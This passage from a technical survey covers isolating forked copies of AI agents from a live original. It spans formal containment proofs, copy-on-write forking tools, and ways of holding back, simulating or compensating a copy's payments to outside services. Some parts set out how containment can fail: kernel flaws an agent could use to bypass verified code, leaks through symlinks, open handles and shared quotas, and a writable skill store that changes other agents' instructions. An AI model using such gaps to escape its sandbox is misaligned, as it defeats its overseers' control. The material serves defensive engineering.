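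Appendix F of the paper explains what goes wrong without A7. Suppose the Airlock's ledger records 1,500 euros of spending, and the agent uses its own access to the account to pay another 900, bringing the total to 2,400. If the ledger still records 1,500, it is wrong. If it changes to 2,400, it violates the contract during an operation that the Airlock had accepted as safe. The developer could rewrite every tool's description to allow for a payment by the agent at any moment, but then no call would be provably safe and the Airlock would have to refuse them all. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore restrict what the agent can reach rather than try to predict what it will do.

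Appendix G gives the argument step by step and allows for actions with more than one possible outcome. In Rushby's machine, each action leads to exactly one next state, but a payment service may reply quickly, slowly or not at all. Condition B therefore compares what can happen in two situations where the world, the records and the running tool are the same. If something other than the agent can take a step in one situation, some sequence of steps without the agent must be able to produce the same result in the other. The sequence may be empty, so the private progress of the proof checker, for example, needs no matching step. The induction then builds a matching run without the agent, one step at a time.

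This argument concerns what can happen but not how often. The lemma would not rule out a copy that raised the share of invoices the original queries from 30% to 95%, because querying and not querying are both possible at either rate. A stronger version of B would require the probability of each new view to depend only on the old view. The induction then works as before, with probabilities of views in place of views.

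To satisfy A7, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a container or small virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. It has no network connection except, if the contract allows one, to the company that serves the agent's model. This exception can compromise a copy's isolation because the original may use the same model service. If the copy's requests slow the service down or cause it to reject the original's requests, the copy has affected the original.

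Isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent can keep direct access to a service if the developer's models cover everything it could do there and the contract still holds. For example, a copy might keep access to a public price list that does not count or limit its readers.

### Checking every exit

The software that passes an agent's actions to the outside world is ordinary code, so its developers can verify it even though nobody can verify the language model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action. The verifier, Dafny, then has to prove that the framework enforces its policy whatever action the model returns.

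The main theorem shows that a detailed description of the framework obeys the policy at every step if two conditions hold. An abstract description of the framework must obey the policy for every possible sequence of actions, and each step of the detailed description must match a step of the abstract one in a way that preserves the policy. For PocketFlow, the policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take at most a set number of steps. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through the two test programs.

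The result extends to a running system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified code, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover an agent that can call Python directly or has its own network access, nor does it cover faults in the operating system or hardware. The formal description also leaves out timing, side channels and programs that run at the same time. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands makes the guarantee almost worthless, because approving the tool permits nearly any action.

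Even if all its assumptions hold, this theorem does not establish noninterference, because the policy applies to each run separately. Suppose the approved list includes the exchange-rate service, and the copy and the original share a quota with one call left. If the copy makes that call, it complies with the policy, but the original's next call is refused. The theorem therefore supports mediated exits, but the firm still has to make sure that nothing on the approved list can affect the original.

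Someone also has to write a correct policy. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and used three automatic tests to reject specifications that were empty or too permissive. In one experiment, a model left a field of its specification unused. The safety rule about that field was then true only because the field was always empty, and the specification passed all three tests. Similarly, a rule that every recorded payment must be under 500 euros holds in any system that records no payments.

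### A proof about a model

All these proofs concern a mathematical model, whereas the firm runs a real machine. Ciliberto and colleagues write that a proof connects a system to its model, but "never the model to the world". They therefore list what the proof leaves open and make someone responsible for each item. In a payment system, for example, a developer can prove that the software records every payment before sending it. The provider commits to never charging more than the agreed limit, and should supply evidence for that commitment. Where neither proof nor commitment is available, the parties can add checks that reduce the risk, or record that they accept it.

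Murray and colleagues reply that their proof covers the kernel's actual C code, so a programming error in that code cannot invalidate it. They argue that an evaluator can then focus on the proof's assumptions, which is much simpler than establishing security from nothing. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, acknowledges that one of those assumptions is false, because the model of the hardware omits some channels through which information can travel. The confidentiality proof therefore holds only for the channels in the model, which do not include timing. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove timing channels completely from ordinary modern hardware, and they recommend reducing how much information can pass through them.

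The integrity theorem does not depend on that assumption, so it is useful to a firm that wants to protect its original but is not worried about leaking secrets. Even if the assumption fails, a copy in another partition cannot change the original's memory, though it may be able to delay the original.

Moon and Varshney argue that the gap between their proof and the running software will not widen as AI improves, because it lies in ordinary code that engineers can audit and repair. They are right that the gap will not widen, but a more capable agent is more likely to find it. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let users gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost a decade. An agent able to find such a flaw could get around the verified code without contradicting the theorem. They therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, so that an agent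 has to get past both.

The objection is weaker against those of the five conditions where an engineer can compare the model with the machine, for example by looking in the copy's files for a payment key or checking which database it has open. A proof about shared machinery depends much more on which effects its model includes, because nobody can list every way in which two programs on one processor might affect each other's speed.

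## What forking tools duplicate and what they leave shared

To meet the first of the five conditions, the copy needs its own files, processes and databases. An engineer could duplicate all of them, but most trials change very little. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, a step changed on average about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the files. Most forking tools therefore let the copy and the original share everything that neither has changed. The copy's state is still separate, as long as the tool catches every write.

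### Copy-on-write, block by block

The usual technique is copy-on-write. Suppose a price list fills three blocks on a disk. At the fork, the system duplicates only the index that records where the blocks are, so both indexes point to the same three blocks. When the original or the copy first writes to a shared block, the system duplicates that block, points the writer's index to the duplicate, and applies the write there.

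| Step | Original reads | Copy reads | Blocks on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer forks the agent | A B C | A B C | 3 |
| The copy changes the second block to X | A B C | A X C | 4 |
| The original changes the third block to Y | A B Y | A X C | 5 |
| The copy changes the second block again, to Z | A B Y | A Z C | 5 |

The last write needs no new block, because the copy already has its own second block. Two complete price lists would have taken six blocks from the start. Memory works the same way, usually in 4 KiB pages.

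The copy's writes don't change what the original reads, so condition A holds for the price list. But the two still share the disk's free space. The copy's first write to each block uses some of it, and if the disk fills, the original's next write may fail.

### Alcatraz: read anything, write elsewhere

After the fork in the table, the copy never sees the original's change to Y. With one-way isolation, by contrast, the copy can read the original's current environment. *Alcatraz*, by Liang, Sun and colleagues, describes an early one-way isolation system that they developed between 2003 and 2009. The system lets people try out untrusted programs and software updates on their own computers without risking their files.

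A program running in Alcatraz can read almost all of the user's real files. When it tries to change something, Alcatraz refuses the request, reports success without doing anything, or makes the change in a private copy hidden from programs outside Alcatraz.

Restriction is simple, but most programs fail under it. A program that changes a price from 200 to 250 and later reads it back should get 250, but under restriction it gets 200. Redirecting only the write to a duplicate file would cause the same failure, because the program would still read 200 from the live file. Alcatraz therefore also redirects every later read of a changed file to the duplicate.

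A program running in Alcatraz reads the live version of a file until it first writes to that file. Suppose the file's first two blocks are A and B, and the original changes the third to Y before the program writes to the file. The program then reads A B Y. If it next changes the second block to X, Alcatraz copies the whole file rather than just that block, so the program gets a private file containing A X Y. After that, it no longer sees the original's changes to the file.

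Some writes affect more than the file itself. Creating a file also changes the list of files in its folder, so Alcatraz has to redirect later reads of that list. A file can also have two names, called hard links, and a program that writes under one name should get the changed contents when it reads under the other. The version of Alcatraz built into the Linux kernel therefore tracks files by their internal numbers as well as their names.

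Alcatraz mostly restricts what a program can do with anything other than files. The program can't send messages or signals to processes outside the sandbox, and it can read the clock but not set it. It can use the network only for services that just answer queries, or where the user has set up a redirection. In one test, Liang and colleagues upgraded a web server inside Alcatraz. When the new server tried to use port 80, the usual port for web traffic, Alcatraz gave it port 3080 instead. The live server continued to answer visitors on port 80.

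The first version, an ordinary program that intercepted requests, slowed the tested software by about 30% to 80%. The kernel version slowed it by about 2% to 18%. Both versions depend on the kernel having no flaw that a program could use to escape.

Liang and colleagues exclude covert channels because they aim to protect the system's integrity rather than its secrets. That is reasonable for a channel that matters only if someone receives the signal, but some of the same routes can harm the original even when nobody does. Alcatraz keeps its private duplicates on the same disk as the live files, so a sandboxed program could fill that disk. Liang and colleagues suggest a quota, which would protect the free space but would not stop the program from keeping the disk so busy that the original's writes slow down.

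### Tools that copy only files

BranchFS, the file system that Wang and Zheng built for *Fork, Explore, Commit*, applies redirection to several copies at once. Each copy, or branch, has a folder for the files it has changed. To find a file for a branch, BranchFS looks first in that branch's folder, then in the folders of the branches it descends from, and finally in the original's files. If a branch deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker so that the search doesn't find the original's version.

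BranchFS creates a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds whether the original has 100 files or 10,000, because it doesn't duplicate any of them at that point. Wang and Zheng measured read speeds of 1,655 megabytes per second through BranchFS, compared with 8,800 without it. A mode that reads unchanged files straight from the disk reached 7,236.

The original stays read-only while branches exist, so a slow copy makes it wait longer. If the delay causes the accounts agent to miss a payment date, the copy has interfered with the agent without changing any of its files.

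BranchFS separates only files, and Wang and Zheng list gaps in that separation. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file's location. If the link gives a full path outside the branch, BranchFS follows it to the live file, so a copy with permission to write there can change the original's data. Hard links, which give one file several names, break once the copy changes the file, so a program that writes under one name can read old contents under another.

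Files opened before the fork can also remain shared. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle, and later writes use the handle without looking up the name again. If a tool redirects only names, writes through an old handle still reach the live file. Alcatraz avoids this by starting the program inside the sandbox, so it has no old handles to the user's files. A tool that forks a running agent has to close or redirect such handles. Wang and Zheng proposed a Linux system call that would duplicate memory, keep branches from interfering with each other's processes, and optionally close these handles, but they had not yet built it.

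*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for individual commands. By default, a supervising program intercepts file requests, sends writes to a private folder, and combines that folder with the live files when a sandboxed program reads. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start-up time. Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast inside the sandbox as outside, within measurement noise.

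Sandlock can also load a program once and then fork about 1,900 workers per second from it. The workers share the program's initial memory by copy-on-write, but they don't yet get their own file branches, so their memory is separate and their files are not. Because "copy-on-write" in a tool's description can refer to memory, files or both, an engineer has to check which is meant.

### Tools that copy running processes

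Copying the files is enough if the engineer can restart every program in the sandbox, but restarting the accounts agent's Python process would lose the invoices it has spent an hour loading into memory. Linux's fork operation duplicates a running process, including its memory, by copy-on-write. However, a process often has several threads, and fork duplicates only the one that calls it. If another thread was holding a lock, the duplicate can wait forever for the lock to be released, because the thread that would release it wasn't copied. The duplicate also inherits the original's end of any open network connection, which the original is still using.

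Dong and colleagues avoid this in DeltaBox by keeping the agent's connections to the model service in a separate proxy program. Between actions, if the agent process has only one thread, DeltaBox forks it and freezes the copy as a template, which it forks to create each new branch. With up to 64 branches, each fork took 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds. If other threads or processes are running, DeltaBox instead uses CRIU, a standard Linux tool that saves a whole group of processes to disk.

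For files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty one on top for each branch. An edit then duplicates only the 4 KB blocks it changes, if the underlying file system supports this. DeltaBox also numbers the layers in order so that it can detect when a process writes through a file handle from an older layer. It then moves the handle to the branch's own layer.

All the branches run in one virtual machine and share its kernel, the proxy and every file outside the project folder that DeltaBox manages. If the firm's ledger database keeps its files elsewhere on that machine, the copy and the original both write to the same ledger, however well DeltaBox duplicates the processes.

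*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) builds on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel for the software running inside it. gVisor keeps the list of processes, the open files and the internal connections in its own memory, so TimeTravelContainer can duplicate them there. It needs no administrator rights and no change to the real kernel.

In tests on a chip-design program that holds several gigabytes in memory, saving the program's state and loading it into a second instance took 86.5 seconds, while a fork took 1.03 seconds, 84 times faster. On a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.0 seconds. The tests replayed fixed commands, so these times exclude the time an agent would spend waiting for a language model.

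Copy-on-write also saved memory, though less as the copies did more work. Six instances of the program working on the larger design needed 14.0 gigabytes just after forking, compared with 50.1 gigabytes for six separate instances. After each had run some checks and edits, they needed 40.9 gigabytes. A machine with 32 gigabytes could therefore have enough memory to fork but run out later, and the original's write might be the one that fails. All the branches also depend on one gVisor-based program and one pool of memory pages. A crash in that program would presumably stop the original too.

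*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) forks a whole desktop, including its browser tabs, open windows, running programs and files. It briefly freezes the original and records how its processes are related, then rebuilds them in a second container with its own process numbers, network and view of the files. A small addition to the kernel lets matching processes in the two containers share memory by copy-on-write. Each container gets its own copy of the screen contents, which change too often for sharing to save much. The length of the freeze doesn't depend on how much memory the desktop uses.

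TClone forked up to 4.9 times faster than a system that cloned virtual machines and up to 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks, including the language model's time, ran up to 1.9 times faster than with the virtual machine system and up to 1.5 times faster than with CRIU.

The NVIDIA group (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) compares its system with TClone by features. Both fork live programs and share their memory, but TClone needs a modified kernel and administrator rights, which many shared computing clusters don't allow. The group also worries that a non-standard kernel module gives hostile software one more thing to attack. They did not time the two systems against each other, and the published speed-ups can't show which forks faster because they use different baselines. One is 84 times faster than reloading a chip-design program, and the other is 3.4 times faster than CRIU.

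For isolation, what each tool leaves shared matters more than what it duplicates. Branches in TClone share the host's kernel directly, so a kernel flaw could let one branch reach another. In TimeTravelContainer, programs make their requests to an imitation kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could have the same effect.

Planarian, by Guo and colleagues at Imperial College London and elsewhere, combines CRIU for processes with a copy-on-write file system. It freezes the container while it saves both, so that neither changes in the meantime. CRIU normally has to save all the memory at the first checkpoint after a restore. Planarian saves only what has changed, which made that checkpoint 11 times faster for a process with 8 gigabytes of memory. In tests on system and database administration tasks, it added 1% to 3% to the running time.

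### Restoring only part of the state

Many agent tools can restore files but not processes. Dong and colleagues give the example of coding agents that reset a project with Git, a tool that records versions of files. Any program still running in the sandbox keeps the memory it had before the reset.

Suppose a trial changes the tax rate in a settings file from 20% to 21%, and a running program loads the new rate. The engineer then restores the file to 20%, but the program keeps calculating with 21%. If the program saves its settings on exit, it will write 21% back to the file.

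The opposite mistake is to restore a process without its files. Suppose a checkpoint saves a program after it has written 100 lines to a log, along with its position in the file. The program writes 30 more lines, and then an engineer restores the program but not the log. The program's next entry overwrites line 101, because its saved position no longer matches the end of the file, which now has 130 lines.

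One remedy is to restart the program and repeat everything it did up to the chosen point. In tests by Dong and colleagues, each restore took an average of 14.2 seconds this way, about half of it spent repeating earlier actions. DeltaBox instead saves files and processes together while the agent is idle between actions. During a restore, it keeps the process waiting until the old files are back in place.

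A sandbox's files and processes can be consistent with each other but not with a remote database. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up database records and writes a local report of its changes. If an engineer restores only the sandbox, the report returns to its earlier version while the changes stay in the database. To avoid this mismatch, Planarian also reverses the database changes it has recorded when it restores a checkpoint. This assumes that nobody else is changing the same records, which may not be true of a ledger that two agents share.

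If the engineer restores the environment but not the conversation record, the agent may look for a file that no longer exists. Rewinding the record too erases the agent's record of what went wrong, so it may repeat the mistake. Planarian keeps the full conversation record and gives the harness a note to add to it, describing the restored environment and the outcome of earlier attempts.

A partial restore inside a separate copy makes the trial unreliable but doesn't change the original. A partial fork is more dangerous, because the copy shares with the original whatever the tool didn't duplicate. If the tool duplicates the Python process but not the settings file, and the copy sets the tax rate in that file to 21%, the original will also use 21% as soon as it reloads its settings.

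### What each tool duplicates

In this table, a dash means that the design leaves the part shared or starts it afresh.

| System | Files | Memory | Processes | Open connections | Clock | Conversation record | Remote state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcatraz | On first write | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| BranchFS | On first write | – | – | – | – | If stored in the branch | – |
| Sandlock | On first write, but not per forked worker | Forked workers only | Forked workers only | – | – | If stored in the branch | – |
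| DeltaBox | Managed folder only | Yes | Yes | Kept in a shared proxy | – | If the agent runs inside | – |
| TimeTravelContainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside the container | – | If the agent runs inside | – |
| TClone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Local end only | – | If the agent runs inside | – |
| Planarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Local end only | – | Kept in full on a restore | Reversed on a restore; forked only if the service allows it |

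Forking tools most often leave the state of outside services shared. A forked desktop can contain a browser logged in to the firm's bank, and Huang and colleagues warn that each branch may try to send messages or submit forms. Even a perfect copy of the browser connects to the same bank account, so forking gives a second agent the chance to use it.

Open connections cause trouble because a tool can duplicate the sandbox's end of a connection, but the program at the other end is still set up to communicate with only one partner. A cautious engineer therefore closes database connections in the copy and opens new ones to a duplicate database.

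A shared clock is mostly harmless, since reading the time doesn't change it. But if an engineer saves a process at nine and restores it at three, the time it reads may jump six hours, and it may treat its requests as timed out. This can spoil a trial, but it can affect the original only if the process then resends a real request.

In most of these designs, the copy and the original also share the kernel, processor and free space. A tool can satisfy the first condition without separating these resources, because the copy's ordinary writes still go to its own files and memory. The fourth condition, on shared machinery, covers them.

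### A live workspace or a cloned one

Each of Docker's sandboxes for coding agents is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The user chooses how the agent gets its files, and Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three options.

With a *direct mount*, the agent works on the user's live folder. Its changes appear on the host as soon as it writes them, and according to the page, there is "no boundary" between its edits and the host's files. A user gets a direct mount by running the usual start command without naming a folder. In *clone mode*, the agent can read the live project but works on a private Git clone inside the virtual machine, and its edits stay there until the user fetches them. A *mountless* sandbox gets no project folder from the host.

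Suppose the firm keeps its payment script in a Git project, and the original runs the script every hour. If an engineer starts a second agent with a direct mount and asks it to try a new version, the original will run a half-finished script at the next hour. The copy's separate kernel doesn't prevent this, because the two agents share the script file. In clone mode, the original keeps running the old script.

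A direct mount can expose files outside the chosen folder. If a file in the folder is a hard link to a file elsewhere, the agent can change the outside file through the link. Docker notes that its access rules don't prevent this, because they check the path the agent used, not the file's other names. Clone mode blocks such writes by making the live project read-only.

Clone mode protects the live project from changes, but the agent can still read every file in it, including password files that Git doesn't track. A Git clone also contains only committed work. If the original agent is halfway through editing the payment script, the copy starts from the last committed version, so a trial that succeeds there may fail on the script in use.

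Some things stay shared in either mode. The sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, and a person may then paste that text somewhere else. Supported agents can also share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents load when needed. Docker describes the store as read-only by default in one passage and as writable in another, so a careful user should set its access explicitly. If a sandbox can write to the store, it can change the instructions that an agent in another sandbox follows later.

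Local tool servers, which give an agent extra abilities such as querying a database, run on the host rather than in the virtual machine. If the engineer connects the copy to a local server for the firm's ledger, the copy can change the live ledger, even though every file in its workspace is private.

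## Actions that reach outside services

Forking tools usually leave outside services shared with the original, so a payment by the copy has to go through the check that the second condition requires. The engineer has to decide what the check should do with the payment. That decision determines the reply the copy receives, and the copy bases its next action on it.

### Messages that a restore cannot take back

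Suppose a program saves its state at 9:00, sends a payment at 9:10 and crashes at 9:11. The recovery software restores the state from 9:00, but the payment stays sent. The restored program has no record of the payment and may make different choices this time. This is the output commit problem, which Strom and Yemini addressed in *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985). In their 2002 survey of recovery methods, Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has paid out.

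The usual solution is to delay each message from the program to the outside world until the recovery software can restore the state that produced it. The software either saves that state or logs the inputs and chance events that led to it. The delay can be short because it ends once the record is safely on disk.

Even with a log, it can be unclear whether an action took place. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that records every action before starting it. If the machine crashes after a payment but before the system records the result, the log shows that a payment was planned, but not whether it was made. Someone has to check with the payment service, or repeat the request in a form that the service will recognise as a repeat. Otherwise a restored agent can pay twice, as Wu and colleagues demonstrated with LangGraph, a framework for building agents.

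A sandboxed copy's messages to outside services may have to wait much longer than messages held by recovery software. Recovery software aims to preserve a program's history, so it can release a message once a record is on disk. But an engineer may deliberately discard a copy's history. Until the engineer commits or discards the copy, nobody knows whether a payment it requested should go through.

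### Which actions can be undone

The risk of letting an action through depends on how much of it a later correction can remove.

| Class | Example | What remains after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Asking for the bank balance | Nothing, if the request changed nothing |
| Reversible | Putting a label on a message in the mailbox | Nothing, once the agent removes the label |
| Compensable | Paying for an order that the seller will refund | Two entries on the bank statement, and perhaps a fee |
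| Irreversible | Emailing a supplier | Whatever the supplier has read |

The same action can be reversible at one service and irreversible at another. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classes a bank transfer as irreversible but a refundable purchase as reversible at a cost. An invoice payment could be either, depending on how the firm pays and whether the supplier will return the money.

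Reads are easy to misclassify. Eisenach and colleagues count them among the actions their system can undo, so agents may take them without review. That is reasonable for local files, but at an outside service, opening a message can mark it as read, and a supplier's link may work only once or notify the supplier that someone opened the invoice. The engineer should classify a request by what it changes at the service, whatever the tool is called. Some mail systems let a program fetch a message without marking it as read, so the same request is a true read there.

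A reversible action can also affect the original before the copy reverses it, as with the price list that the copy changed and later restored.

Eisenach and colleagues also let an agent act without review if a permission limits in advance what the action can reach. A web request to an approved address can qualify, even though nobody can undo it. Such a permission limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't isolate a copy from the original, because the approved address may belong to a service the original also uses.

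### Refusing the payment

Suppose the copy is about to pay supplier R's 400-euro invoice. The live account holds 1,000 euros, and the bank allows no overdraft. A second invoice, for 700 euros, is due the same week.

The simplest check refuses the payment and returns an error. The bank never receives the request, so isolation is complete. But the engineer learns little from the trial about what would happen after a successful payment, because the copy may stop, report a fault or look for another way to pay, none of which the original would do if its payment went through.

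### Holding the payment until commit

The check can instead store the payment, report it to the copy as queued, and send it to the bank only if the engineer commits the copy. The copy can keep working in the meantime, but without the bank's actual response.

If the copy pays both invoices, it is told each time that the payment is queued, so the trial appears to succeed. At commit, the bank accepts the payment of 400 euros but declines the payment of 700 because only 600 euros are left, so the engineer has committed only half of the plan. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software above the level of the tools can't prevent such partial commits, because most outside services offer no way to make two actions succeed or fail together.

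Atomix is a system that decides when an agent's actions become final. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies which accounts, files or records a call may read or change and the class of the action, such as reversible or irreversible. Atomix groups related calls into a transaction, running reversible calls at once and holding irreversible ones. When the agent has finished, the program that coordinates the agents seals the transaction so that no more calls can be added. Atomix then either commits the transaction, which releases the held calls, or aborts it, which discards the held calls and tries to undo the reversible ones.

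Several agents may be working on the same records, so Atomix also has to decide when a sealed transaction may commit. It gives each transaction T a number e(T), with higher numbers for later work. For each resource r, such as supplier R's account, it keeps a number called the frontier. T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

The coordinating program raises the frontier of r to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. Suppose the original's payment to R is transaction 7 and the copy's is transaction 9. The copy's payment has to wait for transaction 7 to finish. If transaction 7 changes something the copy had read, such as the amount still owed, Atomix aborts transaction 9 and lets the copy try again with the new figures. This prevents the copy from paying an invoice the original has already paid, as long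 as both agents work through Atomix. Atomix has no record of a payment the accountant makes on the bank's website.

The same rule can let a copy delay the original. If the original starts transaction 10 for supplier R while the copy's transaction 9 is still open, the original's payment waits until the copy finishes or times out. An engineer who wants isolation would have to keep the copy's transactions out of the original's queue.

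Mohammadi and colleagues tested holding back irreversible actions in workflows that ended by sending a message to a real mail or web destination. They made the workflows fail in five ways, such as by discarding a losing branch, and ran 100 trials of each. None of the 500 messages should have been sent.

| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |
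| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

In a matching set of trials where the message should have gone out, every method delivered all 500 messages. Two older transaction methods also made no mistakes, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for the mail tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The result when the class was wrong matters most to a firm, because a developer assigns the classes by hand.

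Atomix also helped agents recover from faults. In a simulated shop where 30% of tool calls failed, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Agents that restored a checkpoint and replayed finished 16, and agents using the other methods finished at most 2.

Atomix was not designed to isolate a copy. It sends reversible calls to the provider immediately, so a hotel booking made in a trial is a real booking until Atomix cancels it. An optional class also sends calls immediately to payment services that can recognise a repeated request. To isolate the copy, an engineer would have to put all these calls in the irreversible class, and the copy would then receive placeholders instead of confirmations.

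### Judging the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back more of an agent's actions. It writes file changes to a private set of files and puts messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which results came from which earlier ones, and checks the whole chain at the end of the task before releasing anything.

In one example, an agent investigating a failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal on its own, and the summary may not contain the key in its original form. Cordon can still block the message because it has recorded that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs.

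In tests on 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45, but Chen and colleagues built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the tests provide little evidence about how it handles other kinds. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

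With every request approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When the system rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early. Chen and colleagues report savings of about 25% to 28%, but these figures leave out the wait for approval. For a firm, that wait may be most of the delay, since an accountant might take an hour to look at a payment.

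Both systems depend on every outward action passing through them, as the second condition requires. Mohammadi and colleagues list this as an assumption, and their guarantee doesn't cover calls that bypass the adapters. Cordon runs shell commands in a sandbox that blocks the network by default. If a tool needs the network, its requests go through a proxy that allows only listed addresses and records the requests. Recording a request helps with a later investigation but doesn't hold the request back. Chen and colleagues state that they do not prove full noninterference.

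### Sending the payment to a duplicate service

The engineer can also send the payment to a test service that behaves like the real one. Many payment providers offer test accounts for this. The copy gets a realistic reply from the provider's own software, and no real money moves.

The prediction's accuracy depends on what the duplicate contains. A new test account has no history with supplier R, and its balance is whatever the tester sets. If that balance is a million euros, the test account will accept both invoices, although the live account can't cover them. It may also skip checks that the live service performs, such as a fraud check on a new supplier. The engineer also has to confirm that the copy has no key to the live account, because with that key, one wrong address in a settings file would make the test payment real.

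### Inventing the reply

If no duplicate of the service exists, ordinary software or a language model can simulate its replies. Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early system that uses a language model, in 2023. It simulates an agent's tools so that researchers can look for dangerous behaviour without building each tool or risking real damage. The copy stays isolated because no live tools are involved, but the replies are guesses at what the real tools would return.

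Later work tried to make the guesses consistent. *Gecko* (2026) adds a component that tracks the task's state so that later replies can reflect earlier calls. *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses purpose-written software to simulate personal applications and compares its replies with those of the real tools. Before each comparison, the researchers infer the tool's state from the real record and load it into the simulator. On two measures of text similarity, the simulator's replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline that tended to give generic error messages. Loading the right state makes the comparison fair, but a firm running a new trial can't work out the bank's hidden state from a reply it hasn't yet received.

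A simulated service's reply can also look right when its state is wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the full state of a simulated service, a tool call and the tool's source code, and asked them to predict the reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, they got the state right at least 97% of the time. When it changed something, they got the state right in 10% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, although the best model gave the exact reply in 82%. They got the state right for between 36% and 72% of calls that made one change, and at most 4% of calls that made five.

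In the accounts agent's case, the simulated bank might reply "paid" to the payment of 400 euros but leave the balance at 1,000. The copy would not notice the mistake, and the simulated bank would then accept the payment of 700 euros, which the real bank would decline.

These scores probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026. The main tests were run with the models' reasoning turned off, stronger models have appeared since, and Liu and colleagues required an exact match, even for clock times the models could not have known. But the models also had the service's full state and source code, which a bank would not give its customers.

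Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, came closer to realistic replies. They wanted to know how a new OpenAI model would behave in work that employees had given to an older one. A second model invented the tools' replies, with four aids:

- the record of the original run;
- the project's files as they were at the time, in which harmless commands could really run;
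- a database of earlier calls and their replies;
- read-only access to network services.

A judging model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to chance. This shows that the replies were believable, but not that they were correct. A judge might find a balance of 1,200 euros as believable as the true balance of 1,000. Part of the realism came from reading real services, so the simulation is isolated only if those reads change nothing.

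### Paying first and compensating later

The last treatment is to send the real payment and request a refund after the trial. Database researchers use the term "saga", which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987, for a series of steps that each have a correction. Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, reverses database changes this way.

This gives the copy the bank's true reply, but the original is exposed to the payment until the correction takes effect.

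| Day | What happens | Balance if the copy acts | Balance if the copy is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The copy pays 400 euros to R | 600 | 1,000 |
| Tuesday | The original tries to pay the invoice for 700 euros | 600 (declined) | 300 |
| Thursday | R refunds the 400 euros | 1,000 | 300 |

The refund is complete and free of charge, yet the original has failed to pay an invoice that it would otherwise have paid. Condition A failed on Monday, when the copy changed a balance that the original can observe, and a refund on Thursday can't undo that failure. R may also refuse the refund, or may already have shipped goods in response to the payment. Compensation can therefore help recover from mistakes, but it can't provide noninterference at a service that the original might observe or act on before the compensation happens.

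### Whether a copy can be both faithful and isolated

Each treatment gives up either the true reply or some isolation. Williams and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma. Reconstructing the exact state of outside services can be infeasible, but letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. A more general argument has three premises:

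1. To predict what would happen to the original, the copy needs the replies that the service would really give.
2. Some replies depend on earlier requests.
3. Making a request changes the service.

If all three are true, the copy has to make real requests to get the right replies, and those requests change a service that the original also uses. In symbols, let w be the state of the bank. A request a produces the answer reply(w, a) and moves the bank to the state next(w, a). If the copy makes request a₁ and then a₂, the true answer to the second is

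reply(next(w, a₁), a₂).

If w is a balance of 1,000 euros, a₁ is a payment of 400 and a₂ is a payment of 700, the bank refuses a₂ because only 600 euros remain after a₁. The copy can get this answer only if the bank carries out a₁ or something else computes next(w, a₁).

A trial needs true replies when its result depends on something only the bank can determine, such as whether its fraud check will stop a payment to a new supplier. If the engineer only wants to know whether the payment script still writes a valid request after the ledger's columns change, a simple program that checks the format is enough.

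A payment service's answers depend on the copy's earlier requests, but last year's tax rates are the same whatever the copy asked before. The engineer can save answers like these tax rates once and replay them.

Not every request to an outside service violates Condition A, which forbids only changes to what the original can observe. For example, a payment from a separate test account can be harmless. A bank might also offer to check a payment without making it. This works for a single request, but suppose the copy checks a payment of 400 euros and then one of 700 from an account that can cover either but not both. The bank will approve both because the first payment was never made.

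The argument therefore applies when a reply depends on both the service's hidden state and the copy's earlier requests, and those requests change something the original can observe. A series of payments from the live account meets these conditions, but many other trials do not.

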